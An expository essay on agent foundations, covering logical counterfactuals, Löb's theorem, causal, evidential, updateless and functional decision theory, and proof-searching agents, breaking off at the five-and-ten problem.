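# How an agent reasons about its own choice and about successors it cannot simulate

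## Background: programs that reason about programs

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among the actions open to it. The usual formal model treats the agent as separate from the world. Each action leads to an outcome, and the agent picks the action with the best outcome by finding the *a* that maximises f(a), where f gives each action a score. Agent foundations is a smaller field concerned with how this model must change when the agent is itself part of the world, a program that runs inside a larger program and can perhaps read its own code. Such an agent has to reason about itself when it chooses, because its choice is one of the facts about the world it is studying. It also has to do this when it builds a better agent, or rewrites itself into one, because it must then judge a program much like itself whose behaviour it cannot work out in advance.

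Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, and because he is outside the game, he can treat it as a function from button presses to pixels. Emmy lives inside the environment she wants to improve. She has no function to feed inputs into, and the action she will take is another fact about that environment. The tools for thinking about Emmy come mostly from mathematical logic and the theory of computation.

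### The agent and its world as two programs

The simplest version of Emmy's situation leaves out chance. Vladimir Slepnev set it up in *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010) as a pair of ordinary deterministic programs, and later work mostly writes them A() and U(). U() is the universe. It takes no input, runs to the end and returns a number, the utility, which measures how well things went for the agent. Somewhere in its code it calls A(), the agent, which returns an action. A() has the source code of both programs. A minimal universe looks like this:

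```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 10
    else:
        return 5
```

Suppose that A() consists of the single line `return 2`, so U() returns 5. Anyone who reads the code will say that U() would have returned 10 if A() had returned 1. But A() has no inputs and uses no randomness, so "A() returns 1" is false in the way that "7 × 8 = 57" is false, and it is not obvious what it means to ask what would happen if a false piece of arithmetic were true. Soares and Fallenstein make the same point in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* about any deterministic procedure in a deterministic environment. The procedure will select exactly one action, so asking what would happen if it selected another seems ill-defined, yet it has to ask this in order to choose.

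Replacing the call to A() with 1 and running the edited program gives 10 for the universe above, but Vladimir Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) explains why this method doesn't work in general. U() has no parameter for the agent's action, and it may contain a second program that computes the same output as A() from different code, for instance because somebody in the world is predicting the agent. Editing the visible call leaves that prediction unchanged, so the edited world contains an agent that does one thing and a perfect predictor that expects another. To edit the program correctly, one must already know which parts of the world should change with the agent's output, which is what the method was supposed to determine.

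Conditional probability also fails. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that knows it will not take action *a* assigns probability 0 to *a*, so the probability of an outcome given *a* is 0/0, which is undefined.

Philosophers call a conditional whose "if" clause is logically impossible a *counterpossible*. A *logical counterfactual* is a claim about what would follow if a fixed computation returned a given output, including an output it never returns. Some counterpossibles seem sensible. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, roughly the conjecture that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If P = NP were true, much of the cryptography on the internet would fail. That conditional would still look right after someone proved the conjecture false, but formal logic has no obvious way to account for this intuition.

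### How a program gets hold of its own source code

The set-up gives A() its own source code, which may sound impossible. If a program carried a complete copy of its text inside itself, that copy would have to contain a further copy, and so on without end. The way out is to store a template once and use it twice, first as text to print and then as the material that fills the gap in that text. Programmers call a program that prints its own source a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, and the technique *quining*. In Python, two lines are enough:

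```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template with a gap marked `%r`. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result, which is exactly these two lines.

Kleene's second recursion theorem shows that a program can use its own text in any computation. For any program Q that takes the text of a program and a further input x, there is a program e such that e(x) = Q(e, x) for every x. In other words, e does what Q would do if given the text of e. To construct e, let s(p) be the text of a program that, on input x, runs p on p's own text and x. Let d be the program that, given p and x, computes s(p) and then runs Q on s(p) and x. Let e = s(d). On input x, e runs d on d and x, so d computes s(d), which is e, and runs Q(e, x). Therefore, for any procedure that takes a description of an agent as an argument, there is an agent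 that runs that procedure on its own description.

An agent that has its own source code has a model of its computation, but it doesn't thereby know what that computation will return. "Self-prediction" can mean having the model or knowing the output, and much of the difficulty is in getting from the first to the second. If A() begins by running A() to find its output, it never finishes, because the inner copy begins the same way. The agent therefore needs a way to establish facts about a program without executing it, and the standard way is proof.

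### Proofs about programs

Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is a short list of axioms about the natural numbers, covering addition, multiplication and induction. It can express facts about programs because programs are strings of symbols, and a fixed scheme can assign every string a number. A finished run is also a finite string, which lists the machine's successive states. So "A() returns 2" becomes the claim that some number codes a correct run of A() ending in the output 2.

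If a program halts with a certain output, PA can prove that it does by going through the run step by step. There is no such guarantee for programs that run forever. If a consistent theory could prove "this program never halts" for every program that runs forever, then a program could decide whether any given program halts by searching side by side for a proof of halting and a proof of not halting until it finds one. Turing showed that no program can decide this.

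Proofs are also strings and can be checked mechanically, so PA can express "there is a number that codes a correct PA proof of the sentence P". Logicians abbreviate this as □P and read it "P is provable". The formula □P is a sentence of arithmetic, which PA may or may not prove, while PA ⊢ P is a statement from outside PA that PA proves P. Provability is also different from truth. If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem it has no proof of a sentence that amounts to "PA does not prove this sentence", so that sentence is true.

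PA's word for "if" is the arrow of material implication. P → Q is false only when P is true and Q is false, and in every other case it is true. It follows that a false P implies everything. Logicians call the corresponding rule of proof the *principle of explosion*: whoever can refute P can prove P → Q for any Q whatever. One line of code is enough to see it at work on an agent:

```
def A(): return 2
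```

PA proves A() = 2, hence A() ≠ 1, and hence all of these:

- A() = 1 → U() = 10
- A() = 1 → U() = 0
- A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000

The first is what a sensible person would have said about the universe above, but the others are equally good theorems. Soares and Fallenstein work through a case with three actions, Low, Med and High, worth 1, 2 and 3, and an agent whose only code is "return Low". PA proves that the agent does not return Med, so it also proves that if the agent returns Med, the outcome is 3. A procedure that ranks actions by such theorems can then choose Med as the best action. The theorems are correct, but their arrow does not mean what a chooser means by "if". As proof-searching agents will show, the arrow can still guide choices surprisingly well as long as the agent has no proof of what it will not do.

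### Löb's theorem

Gödel had studied a sentence that denies its own provability. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence that asserts its own provability. If PA proves B ↔ □B, what can one conclude about B? Martin Löb published the answer in 1955, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, and his result covers far more than Henkin's case.

**Löb's theorem.** If PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P.

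The proof needs three facts about the box, the *derivability conditions*:

- (D1) If PA ⊢ P, then PA ⊢ □P.
- (D2) PA ⊢ □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- (D3) PA ⊢ □P → □□P.

If PA proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. PA also proves that proofs can be chained together, and the reasoning behind D1 can be carried out within PA. The last ingredient is Gödel's diagonal lemma, which does for sentences what quining does for programs. For any property that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence B that PA proves equivalent to "B has this property".

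1. Assume PA ⊢ □P → P.
2. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence B with PA ⊢ B ↔ (□B → P). Informally, B reads "if this sentence is provable, then P".
3. Apply D1 and D2 to the left-to-right half of step 2: PA ⊢ □B → □(□B → P).
4. By D2 again, PA ⊢ □(□B → P) → (□□B → □P). Together with step 3 this gives PA ⊢ □B → (□□B → □P).
5. By D3, PA ⊢ □B → □□B, so step 4 shortens to PA ⊢ □B → □P.
6. With the assumption in step 1, PA ⊢ □B → P.
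7. Step 6 is the right-hand side of the equivalence in step 2, so PA ⊢ B, and by D1, PA ⊢ □B.
8. From steps 6 and 7, PA ⊢ P.

PA can go through the same argument about itself, so it also proves the formal version, □(□P → P) → □P.

The sentence □P → P means "if PA can prove P, then P is true". Every sentence of this form is true, because everything PA proves about the numbers is true. But Löb's theorem shows that PA proves such a sentence only when it also proves P. If P is a falsehood such as 2 + 2 = 5, then □P → P is equivalent to the claim that PA cannot prove P, as Patrick LaVictoire's *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* explains. If PA proved that claim, it would also prove □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that 2 + 2 = 5. So unless PA is inconsistent, it cannot prove that it will never prove a falsehood, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

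Adding the missing trust as axioms does not help. A theory whose axioms include "if this theory proves P, then P" for every sentence P proves every sentence, including the false ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many logics of knowledge take "if one knows P, then P" as a basic principle, but the logic of provability cannot include the corresponding principle.

The theorem also has a constructive side, which is easiest to see in a program:

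```
def H():
    for p in all_strings_in_order_of_length():
        if p is a PA proof of "H() == 1":
            return 1
```

H() refers to itself by quining, and it returns 1 if it ever finds a proof that it returns 1. PA proves from the code that if such a proof exists, the search will reach it, so PA ⊢ □(H() = 1) → H() = 1. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves H() = 1, so the search finds a proof rather than running forever, and H() returns 1. The reasoning sounds circular but is valid. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that produced much of this literature, quotes LaVictoire on why MIRI's papers keep citing a logic theorem from the 1950s. LaVictoire explains that the theorem illustrates the kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

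### Facts that nobody has computed yet

Most reasoning about programs stops well short of proof. For example, the definition of pi determines the decimal digit in position 10^100, but nobody has computed it. Anyone who understands the definition has all the information needed to work out the digit, yet a sensible person would still say the chance that it is a 7 is about one in ten. This kind of uncertainty, about facts that follow from what one already knows but has not yet worked out, is called *logical uncertainty*.

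A real reasoner can know exactly how a machine works without knowing what it will do, and standard probability theory cannot represent this kind of uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, imagine a box with one chute going in and two coming out, and inside it a complicated contraption that sends a ball to one exit or the other. Standard theory can represent uncertainty about which contraption is in the box. But it treats every reasoner as *logically omniscient*, aware of all the consequences of what it believes, so it assumes that a reasoner who knew the contraption would also know where the ball comes out.

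Assigning probabilities requires a set of possibilities, but a given digit of pi has only one possible value. Soares and Fallenstein describe the usual answer, which is to spread probability over complete and consistent theories, each of which assigns a truth value to every sentence. A limited reasoner can't fully check a theory for consistency, so it has to use assignments in which it hasn't yet found a contradiction and discard each one when a contradiction appears. Until then, it counts both a world in which the digit is 3 and a world in which it is 7 as possible.

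### One's own output and a successor's

For an agent, the value of A() is the same kind of fact as the digit of pi. The source code determines it, and the agent has the source code but has not finished the computation. The difference, as Nesov puts it, is that although the agent usually cannot infer whether a statement such as A() = 1 is true, it can make the statement true by returning 1, which nobody can do for a digit of pi. So the agent needs to know what would follow, for U() and for every other program whose behaviour is tied to its own, if it returned an output that it may never return. This requires a model of its own computation that does not settle the output in advance, because once the agent can prove that it will not take an action, the principle of explosion lets it prove any conditional about taking that action. The question remains what would make such a conditional correct.

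The other question concerns a *successor*, meaning any later agent whose design the present agent approves, including its own modified self. If the present agent could work out everything the successor would do, the successor would not be any smarter. Soares and Fallenstein credit Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) with naming this observation the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds better than their own. The agent must therefore base its approval of a smarter successor on general reasoning about it, called *Vingean reflection*, which requires good grounds for trusting a computation whose outputs the agent cannot foresee. Löb's theorem prevents an agent that relies on proofs in PA from establishing that its own reasoning is sound, so it cannot trust a successor on the grounds that the successor reasons much as it does. Researchers call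 this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

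## Why choosing requires a model of one's own computation

If an agent can prove it will not take an action, it can also prove every statement of the form "if I take this action, then X", so it needs another way to work out what would happen if it took the action. The early proposals came from considering worlds where the agent's computation runs in more than one place. In such worlds, what else the agent imagines changing along with its choice matters a great deal, and under the standard theory of rational choice it arguably imagines too little changing.

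### Two copies of one program

The simplest case is a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs. Each player either cooperates (C) or defects (D), without communicating. If both cooperate they get 2 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. From the first player's side the universe looks like this:

```
payoff = {("C","C"): 2, ("D","D"): 1,
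          ("D","C"): 3, ("C","D"): 0}

def U():
    mine  = A()
    other = A()
    return payoff[mine, other]
```

Causal decision theory (CDT), the standard account in academic philosophy, compares actions by what they would cause. Judea Pearl's causal graphs make this precise. A graph has a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. To evaluate an action, the agent cuts the arrows leading into its own action node, sets the node to that action, and recalculates only what lies downstream. Soares and Fallenstein apply this to the two identical programs. Neither player's action causes the other's, so the graph has no arrow between them, and the agent works with some fixed probability p that the other player cooperates:

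- Cooperating is worth 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p.
- Defecting is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1.

Defecting comes out ahead by 1 whatever p is. Both copies reason this way, and both get 1.

The extra 1 comes from varying one player's action while holding the other's fixed, which cannot happen in any run of U(). If the agent instead varies the output of A(), both lines of the program change together, and the agent compares 2 for "C" with 1 for "D". An agent that makes this comparison cooperates, although it cares only about its own payoff.

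Many decision theorists still defend defection because nothing one player does can affect the other and defecting always yields one more. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, answer by asking what a CDT agent would do if it could rewrite itself. Before the agent is copied, a rewrite that makes it cooperate would cause both copies to cooperate, so it rewrites itself and gets 2. Just after the copying, it turns down the same opportunity because the other copy is now causally separate. Its preferences are the same at both times, so preferences alone do not determine which action is best, and the agent also needs a way of constructing counterfactuals. This makes CDT's counterfactuals look less like a neutral default, though it doesn't prove that the cooperating agent's are right.

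The opponent need not be an exact copy. Suppose it matches the agent's action with probability q and otherwise does the opposite. Cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q, so cooperating is better whenever q is above 3/4. Soares and Fallenstein use the example of an opponent that matches 80% of the time, which makes cooperating worth 1.6 and defecting worth 1.4. They also point out that an artificial agent could be in roughly this position with its own programmers, who know how it works and can predict it fairly well.

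### Choosing an output instead of an act

Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky independently had the idea that an agent evaluating its options should vary the output of its algorithm. Dai set it out in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), and Yudkowsky in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010).

Yudkowsky's theory adds nodes for logical facts to the causal graph. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one new node stands for the output of A(), with arrows to both players' actions. The agent sets this node to "C", recalculates everything downstream, then does the same for "D". This procedure differs from CDT's only in where the agent intervenes.

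Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) also varies the algorithm's output, but in the form that Soares and Fallenstein present, the output is a whole *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, and only then looks up the action for what it has observed. They illustrate the difference with a case of blackmail. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly has written a computer virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. The agent can stop the virus after its release by paying $100 million, and the researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. An agent that decides after the release pays because that loses less money, and the researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent that compares policies chooses to refuse, because the researcher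 will then not release the virus.

An agent that chooses policies can still go wrong if it uses causal counterfactuals. Suppose the researcher stole a copy of the agent's original source code some time ago and will use it to make the prediction. The agent can now commit to refusing. An agent reasoning causally sees no value in committing, because the prediction depends on the copy, which nothing it does now can affect. But if the agent treats its choice as the output of a computation that the copy also runs, it expects the copy to commit if it does, so it commits. UDT therefore needs the agent both to choose policies and to treat its choice as the output of a computation. UDT later came in two versions, and one line of work turned it into an agent that searches for proofs.

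### A model of the computation without its output

Both theories require an agent to find its own computation in the world, along with everything that depends on it. This is easy in the U() above, because A() appears by name. But Soares and Fallenstein ask how the agent would recognise its algorithm in an opponent written in a foreign programming language or in deliberately obscure code. If an opponent copies the agent 80% of the time, the graph needs a node for the random part as well as an arrow from A(). Some opponents act on a rough model of the agent without containing its algorithm. Even CDT has to treat a physical mass of transistors as a single action node, and the newer theories must also separate algorithms from the physical processes that carry them out.

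One meaning of self-prediction is having a model of one's own computation, and even this is difficult. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft from a website of explanatory articles, acknowledges that the graphs of timeless decision theory may be unable to represent anything more complicated than one exact algorithm running in two places. It also lists as an open problem how to state such a theory for an agent that does not fully know its own code, such as a human.

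Self-prediction can also mean knowing what the computation will output, but the agent doesn't need to know this, as Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) explicitly state in *Functional Decision Theory*. The agent's world-model contains a variable that stands for the output of its decision procedure on its present inputs. Kleene's theorem allows this self-reference, and the agent can reason with the variable without knowing its value, just as we can use a symbol for an unknown digit of pi.

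Knowing the value can do harm, and the clearest cases involve *evidential decision theory* (EDT), the main rival of CDT in the older literature. An EDT agent rates each action by how well things are likely to go given that it takes that action, using ordinary conditional probability. If its model of itself is accurate enough, the actions it won't take have probability zero, so the conditional probabilities it needs to rate them are undefined. Leaving those actions out of the comparison does not help. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent that must choose between $1 and $100 and is certain it will take the $1. With the $100 left out, it takes the $1, which makes its belief true.

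Adding a little uncertainty doesn't solve this problem. Suppose there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray makes the agent do the opposite of what it decided, after which it must pay $1,000 for a medical check-up. If the agent expects to choose the $1, it reasons that taking the $100 would mean a ray had struck, leaving it $900 poorer, so it takes the $1. The conditional probabilities are correct, but they cover taking the $100 by accident, and the agent wants to know what would happen if it chose the $100.

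Arbital uses an arithmetic analogy to explain which possibilities a deciding agent should leave open. Only one output of the agent's algorithm is possible, but the agent usually doesn't know which one while it is still deciding. Supposing that the algorithm returns "D" is like supposing that 91 is prime, which is false (91 = 7 × 13) but not obviously so. Supposing that it returns "D" here and "C" in an identical program is like supposing that 91 is prime on some occasions and composite on others, which is clearly absurd even to someone who hasn't found the factors. On this view, a CDT agent facing its copy errs by reasoning about impossibilities it could already recognise. A causal decision theorist can answer that the agent is imagining a change in one physical event, not reasoning about algorithms.

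### Simulation and the contrary program

An agent cannot learn its output by first running its own program in full. Suppose A() begins with a complete run of A() and halts after n steps. The inner run executes the same program, so it also takes n steps, and the outer run then needs at least one more to return an answer. The outer run would therefore take more than n steps, which contradicts the assumption, so A() never halts.

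A cheaper method of prediction would avoid the regress, but then the agent can act on the result. Consider a program that does the opposite of any prediction it receives:

```
def contrary(prediction):
    if prediction == "C":
        return "D"
    else:
        return "C"
```

Now let P be any program that reads the text of another program and always halts with the answer "C" or "D". By quining, there is an agent that hands its own text to P and then defies the answer:

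```
def A():
    return contrary(P(source_of_A))
```

P is wrong about A(), however sophisticated P is. The argument is close to Turing's, and it applies to any predictor whose answer the agent consults. An outsider can predict A() perfectly well by running it, as long as the agent isn't told the prediction. The problem arises when the prediction is an input to the choice, and the agent's prediction of itself easily becomes one.

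One could also write a program that does whatever P predicts. Every prediction P makes about it comes true, including predictions of bad choices, so the predictions give it no guidance. The EDT agent with its $1 is such a program.

A CDT agent can become a contrary program without anyone designing it to be one. Allan Gibbard and William Harper based a well-known decision problem on the story of a man who meets Death in Damascus. In the version in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Death tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and you value your life at $1,000. Death is a perfect predictor and decided yesterday which city he will look in. If you are sure you will stay, you are sure Death will be in Damascus, so by causal reasoning fleeing would save your life. By the same reasoning, staying would save it if you are sure you will flee.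 Arbital notes that a CDT agent that observes its suspected action, updates and recalculates can therefore loop forever.

### Whether a deliberating agent can predict its own act

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether an agent can have such forecasts. Isaac Levi held that "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that an agent has no probabilities for the actions it is still choosing between. Wolfgang Spohn had defended a similar principle in 1977. A common argument for this view treats probabilities as betting odds. If someone offers you a bet on whether you will raise your hand, you can make sure you win, so the odds you accept don't reveal what you expected to do.

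In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2012), Spohn argues, without relying on bets, that a model of a decision should leave out the agent's belief about how it will act. A rational agent forms an intention from its beliefs and desires. It may then believe that it will act as it intends, but this belief comes after the intention and plays no part in forming it. Pearl's procedure similarly cuts the arrows into the action node, which removes whatever the model implied about how likely each action was.

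James Joyce and Alan Hájek disagree, Hájek in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). Spohn himself states the obvious case for their view, which is that people predict what others will do and have far more information about themselves. Joyce's account of deliberation also uses such predictions. *Cheating Death in Damascus* works through his account with numbers. Let s be your probability that you will stay. Since Death will be wherever you are, s is also your probability that he is in Damascus. Staying is then worth 1,000(1 − s) and fleeing is worth 1,000s − 1.

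If you start with s = 0.9, staying is worth 100 and fleeing 899. You believe you are rational, so this result is evidence that you will flee, and therefore that Death is in Aleppo. You lower s somewhat and calculate again. If you adjust in the right way, the process stops where the two values are equal, at s = 0.5005. You are then indifferent, and Joyce permits either choice. So an agent can have probabilities for its own actions, and learn from them, provided it does not become certain too soon.

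These probabilities don't repair the counterfactuals. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a version of the dilemma in which survival is worth $1,000,000 and the agent can pay $1 for a coin that even Death cannot predict. Tossing it to choose a city gives a real 50% chance of living, but a CDT agent declines the offer. It evaluates each city as if Death's location were independent of its choice, so it calculates that one of them already gives it at least an even chance, even though it knows Death will be in whichever city it chooses.

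Spohn's 2012 paper accommodates both sides. He defines an ordinary *decision graph* as one that contains the agent's possible actions and other events, but nothing that causes the actions. A *reflexive decision graph* adds a node for the agent's own deciding, the state of belief and desire that leads to the action. He explains the difference with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow that will make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and the reward does not depend on whether you drink. In the ordinary graph, drinking leads only to illness, so you won't drink, and because you know this, you can't intend to. In the reflexive graph, a decision made before midnight causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, so the best decision is to drink and to stick to that decision.

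Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An open box beside it holds $1,000, and you may take one box or both. Since the prediction is already made, a CDT agent takes both. Spohn draws a graph in which the agent's decision is a common cause of the prediction and the act, and in this graph taking one box is better by ordinary causal standards. Deleting the decision node leaves an arrow from the act to the earlier prediction, which looks like backwards causation but only records the common cause. This account requires the agent to have been in some sense committed to one box before the prediction, perhaps without ever having thought about it. Spohn admits that this requirement may be the weak part of his account.

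A version of the regress also arises in Spohn's graph. The value of the node for the present decision is the agent's present decision situation, but the whole reflexive model is supposed to represent that situation too, and a model can't be a proper part of itself. Spohn solves this by making the node's value a smaller model, obtained by deleting that node and the arrows into the actions being decided. The smaller model contains everything relevant to the choice but no probabilities for the act. The full model adds the agent's belief that it is in this situation, and with that belief a prediction of what it will do. The agent can therefore predict its act without the prediction influencing its choice.

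### Functional decision theory

In Spohn's graph the common cause is a state of the agent's mind. Functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to timeless decision theory that Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, puts a mathematical function there. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the universe will both answer 7336 when asked for 6288 + 1048, even if they have no shared history. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of two such systems *subjunctively depends* on the function they both compute. A predictor with an accurate model of an agent stands in this relation to the agent's decision function. The definition is:

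```
FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximises
               E( V | do( "FDT(P, G, x)" = a ) )
```

Here P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a graph of what depends on what, x is what the agent has observed, and V is the value of the outcome. The quoted expression names a node in the graph, and *do* is Pearl's operation of setting a node and recalculating the nodes downstream of it. CDT's formula is almost the same, but it has the physical act in place of the function. The two theories also differ in that a CDT agent updates its probabilities on x, whereas an FDT agent uses x to select the node it sets.

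For Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the graph has arrows from the function's node to both the act and the prediction. Setting the node to "one box" gives an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Setting it to "both boxes" gives 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

An EDT agent makes the same choice, but EDT and FDT agents choose differently when a correlation has nothing to do with prediction. Suppose you receive a letter asking for $1,000 from an honest predictor, who sends it only if either your house has no termites and you will pay, or it has termites and you won't. Termites would cost you $1,000,000. An EDT agent pays, because paying is a sign that the house has no termites. In the FDT agent's graph, the function's output affects whether the letter arrives but not whether there are termites, so the agent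 refuses to pay.

Fiona, Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT agent, is almost certain that she will take one box in Newcomb's problem, so she is about 99% sure that the closed box is full. Unlike a contrary program, she does not conclude that she should take both boxes, because she evaluates that option by setting the node for her decision function in her graph, which also changes the prediction. Her near-certainty about her own output doesn't affect this evaluation, since her conditionals come from the graph and not from her beliefs about what she will do.

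FDT's recommendation then depends on the graph, which the theory assumes the agent already has. Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred an operation that takes any logical sentence and returns the probabilities that would hold if it were true, but they say it is not clear how to define one. They also consider having the agent ask "what if I used a different decision function?", which sounds less paradoxical. This doesn't help in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has modelled the function the agent actually uses, so the agent would also have to imagine all such predictions changing. They call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT, and say that working out subjunctive dependence from observation is perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. *Cheating Death in Damascus* adds that a full theory needs a measure of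 how similar two algorithms are.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false. But this comparison covers only part of the problem, because mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is false, while Fiona has to evaluate an output she can almost rule out. Some later researchers have proposed dropping logical counterfactuals altogether.

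### Objections to functional decision theory

Causal decision theorists have long said that people who take one box get rich because the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to what the agent does, not to how it decides. They call such problems *fair* and claim to know of none where FDT does worse than a rival. But they have no formal definition of fairness, and they point out why one is hard to find. If someone punishes any agent that makes the same choice as a copy of Fiona, who uses FDT, the payoff depends only on behaviour, but Fiona always loses and a CDT agent might not.

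Another complaint is that Fiona acts as though she could control mathematics and the past. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she believes no such thing, and that a CDT agent in a deterministic world is in the same position, since it also imagines acts it was never going to perform. Arbital similarly argues that there are no counterfactual worlds to inspect, so nobody can call one way of imagining them false just because it differs from another. That seems right, but it shows only that the causal rule has no special authority, and doesn't supply the missing rule for impossible cases.

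The hardest cases are those in which the agent can see that its policy has gone wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares describe one in which a blackmailer threatens to do $1,000,000 of damage unless the agent pays $1,000. The blackmailer makes the threat only when she predicts that the agent will pay, and her predictions are wrong with probability 0.0009. A policy of paying costs $1,000 every time, while a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, so Fiona, who follows functional decision theory, refuses. Fiona refuses even after receiving the threat, when she knows that the prediction was wrong and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000.

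In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill gives a more extreme case. You must take one of two boxes, Left or Right. Right costs $100. A predictor who errs once in 10^24 cases put a bomb in Left if she predicted that you would take Right, and her note tells you that she did, so taking Left means burning to death. An FDT agent still takes Left, because that policy saves $100 in practically every case and kills the agent in one case in 10^24. MacAskill thinks this is plainly the wrong choice for someone who can see the bomb. Defenders of FDT reply, as they do for the blackmail letter, that an agent should judge its choice across all the situations in which it would have to make it. Adding up payoffs can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether the agent should still count situations it knows it isn't in.

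Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) describes a case with no predictor. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he is sure would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. So FDT tells him to have children, even though he already exists and his choice can't change that. A defender of FDT has to accept this advice or deny that father and son were computing the same function.

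That denial would need a standard for when two processes compute the same function, and MacAskill doubts that there is one. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. Whether it computes the same function as ours depends on how its users interpret the sign, not on the calculator's physical properties. If the same is true of predictors, FDT's advice will sometimes depend on a question that has no answer. The worry is less pressing for an agent that has the complete source code of its world, because it can ask what U() would return without first deciding which parts of U() are copies of itself.

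## Agents that decide by searching for proofs

An agent that has the source code of its world can evaluate an action *a* by searching for a proof in Peano Arithmetic (PA) of the sentence A() = a → U() = o, which it reads as "if I do *a*, the outcome is *o*". It does not have to locate its copies first, because any proof that gets from A() = a to a value for U() already accounts for the places where the world runs the agent's computation, even if the code there looks different.

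Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* describes an early agent of this kind. The agent searches all proofs up to a fixed length, records every theorem of the form A() = a → U() = u, and returns the action from the theorem with the highest u. In Newcomb's problem, PA can prove from U()'s code alone that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so the agent takes one.

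Slepnev argues that the principle of explosion does not ruin the comparison, even though the agent takes only one of the actions in these theorems. If the search turned up a proof that the agent does not take some action, a slightly longer proof would show that this action yields a trillion dollars. The agent would then take it, and PA would have proved a falsehood about a program that halts, which a consistent PA cannot do.

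The agent can't prove that it won't take both boxes, even though it has seen that $1,000,000 is more than $1,000. It would first have to prove that its search finds no theorem saying that taking both boxes yields more than $1,000,000. As a comment under the post points out, this follows only if PA is consistent, which PA can't prove. PA can still prove what the agent will output by tracing the whole search step by step, but that proof is far longer than the search limit.

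The limit is a weak point because it is a number in the agent's code that nobody can derive from U(). Later versions were meant to work without it.

### Proof-based UDT

Soares and Fallenstein give a version with no limit, which they call proof-based UDT, after updateless decision theory. They write E() for the environment:

```
def UDT(E, A):
    for o in outcomes_from_best_to_worst:
        for a in actions:
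            if PA proves "A() = a → E() = o":
                return a
    return first_action_in_the_list
```

The function takes the text of the environment and the text of the program whose options it judges. The outer loop goes through the conceivable outcomes from best to worst, and the inner loop tries each action in turn. For each pair, the algorithm checks whether PA has a proof of any length that the action leads to the outcome. No ordinary program can always determine this, so the algorithm needs a *halting oracle*, a hypothetical device that reports whether any given program halts. The last line applies when PA has no such proof for any pair. To make an agent that decides this way, let A() be the program that runs UDT on E's text and its own. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists.

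In the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, the possible outcomes for one player are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the run is short:

- For outcome 3 and action C, PA finds no proof, because if A() returns C, so does the other player, and the payoff is 2.
- For outcome 3 and action D, PA finds no proof, because both players then defect and the payoff is 1.
- For outcome 2 and action C, PA has a proof, so the algorithm returns C.

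The same loop works for whole policies. Soares and Fallenstein apply it to the blackmailer who holds an old copy of the agent's source code. The outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0 for no blackmail, −100 for paying and −150 for refusing after the virus is released. PA can prove that a policy of refusing leads to 0, because the blackmailer's copy would refuse too, but it cannot prove this for a policy of paying. The algorithm therefore returns "refuse" without being given the copy's location.

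Both runs depend on certain statements being unprovable in PA. If PA could prove that A() returns D, it could also prove that cooperating yields 3.

### The five-and-ten problem

Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that such proofs threaten agents of this kind. A *spurious proof* is a valid proof of "if I do this, the result is bad" that holds only because the agent does not do it. The standard example is a choice between a $5 note and a $10 note:

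```
def U():
    if A() == 5:  return 5
    if A() == 10: return 10
```

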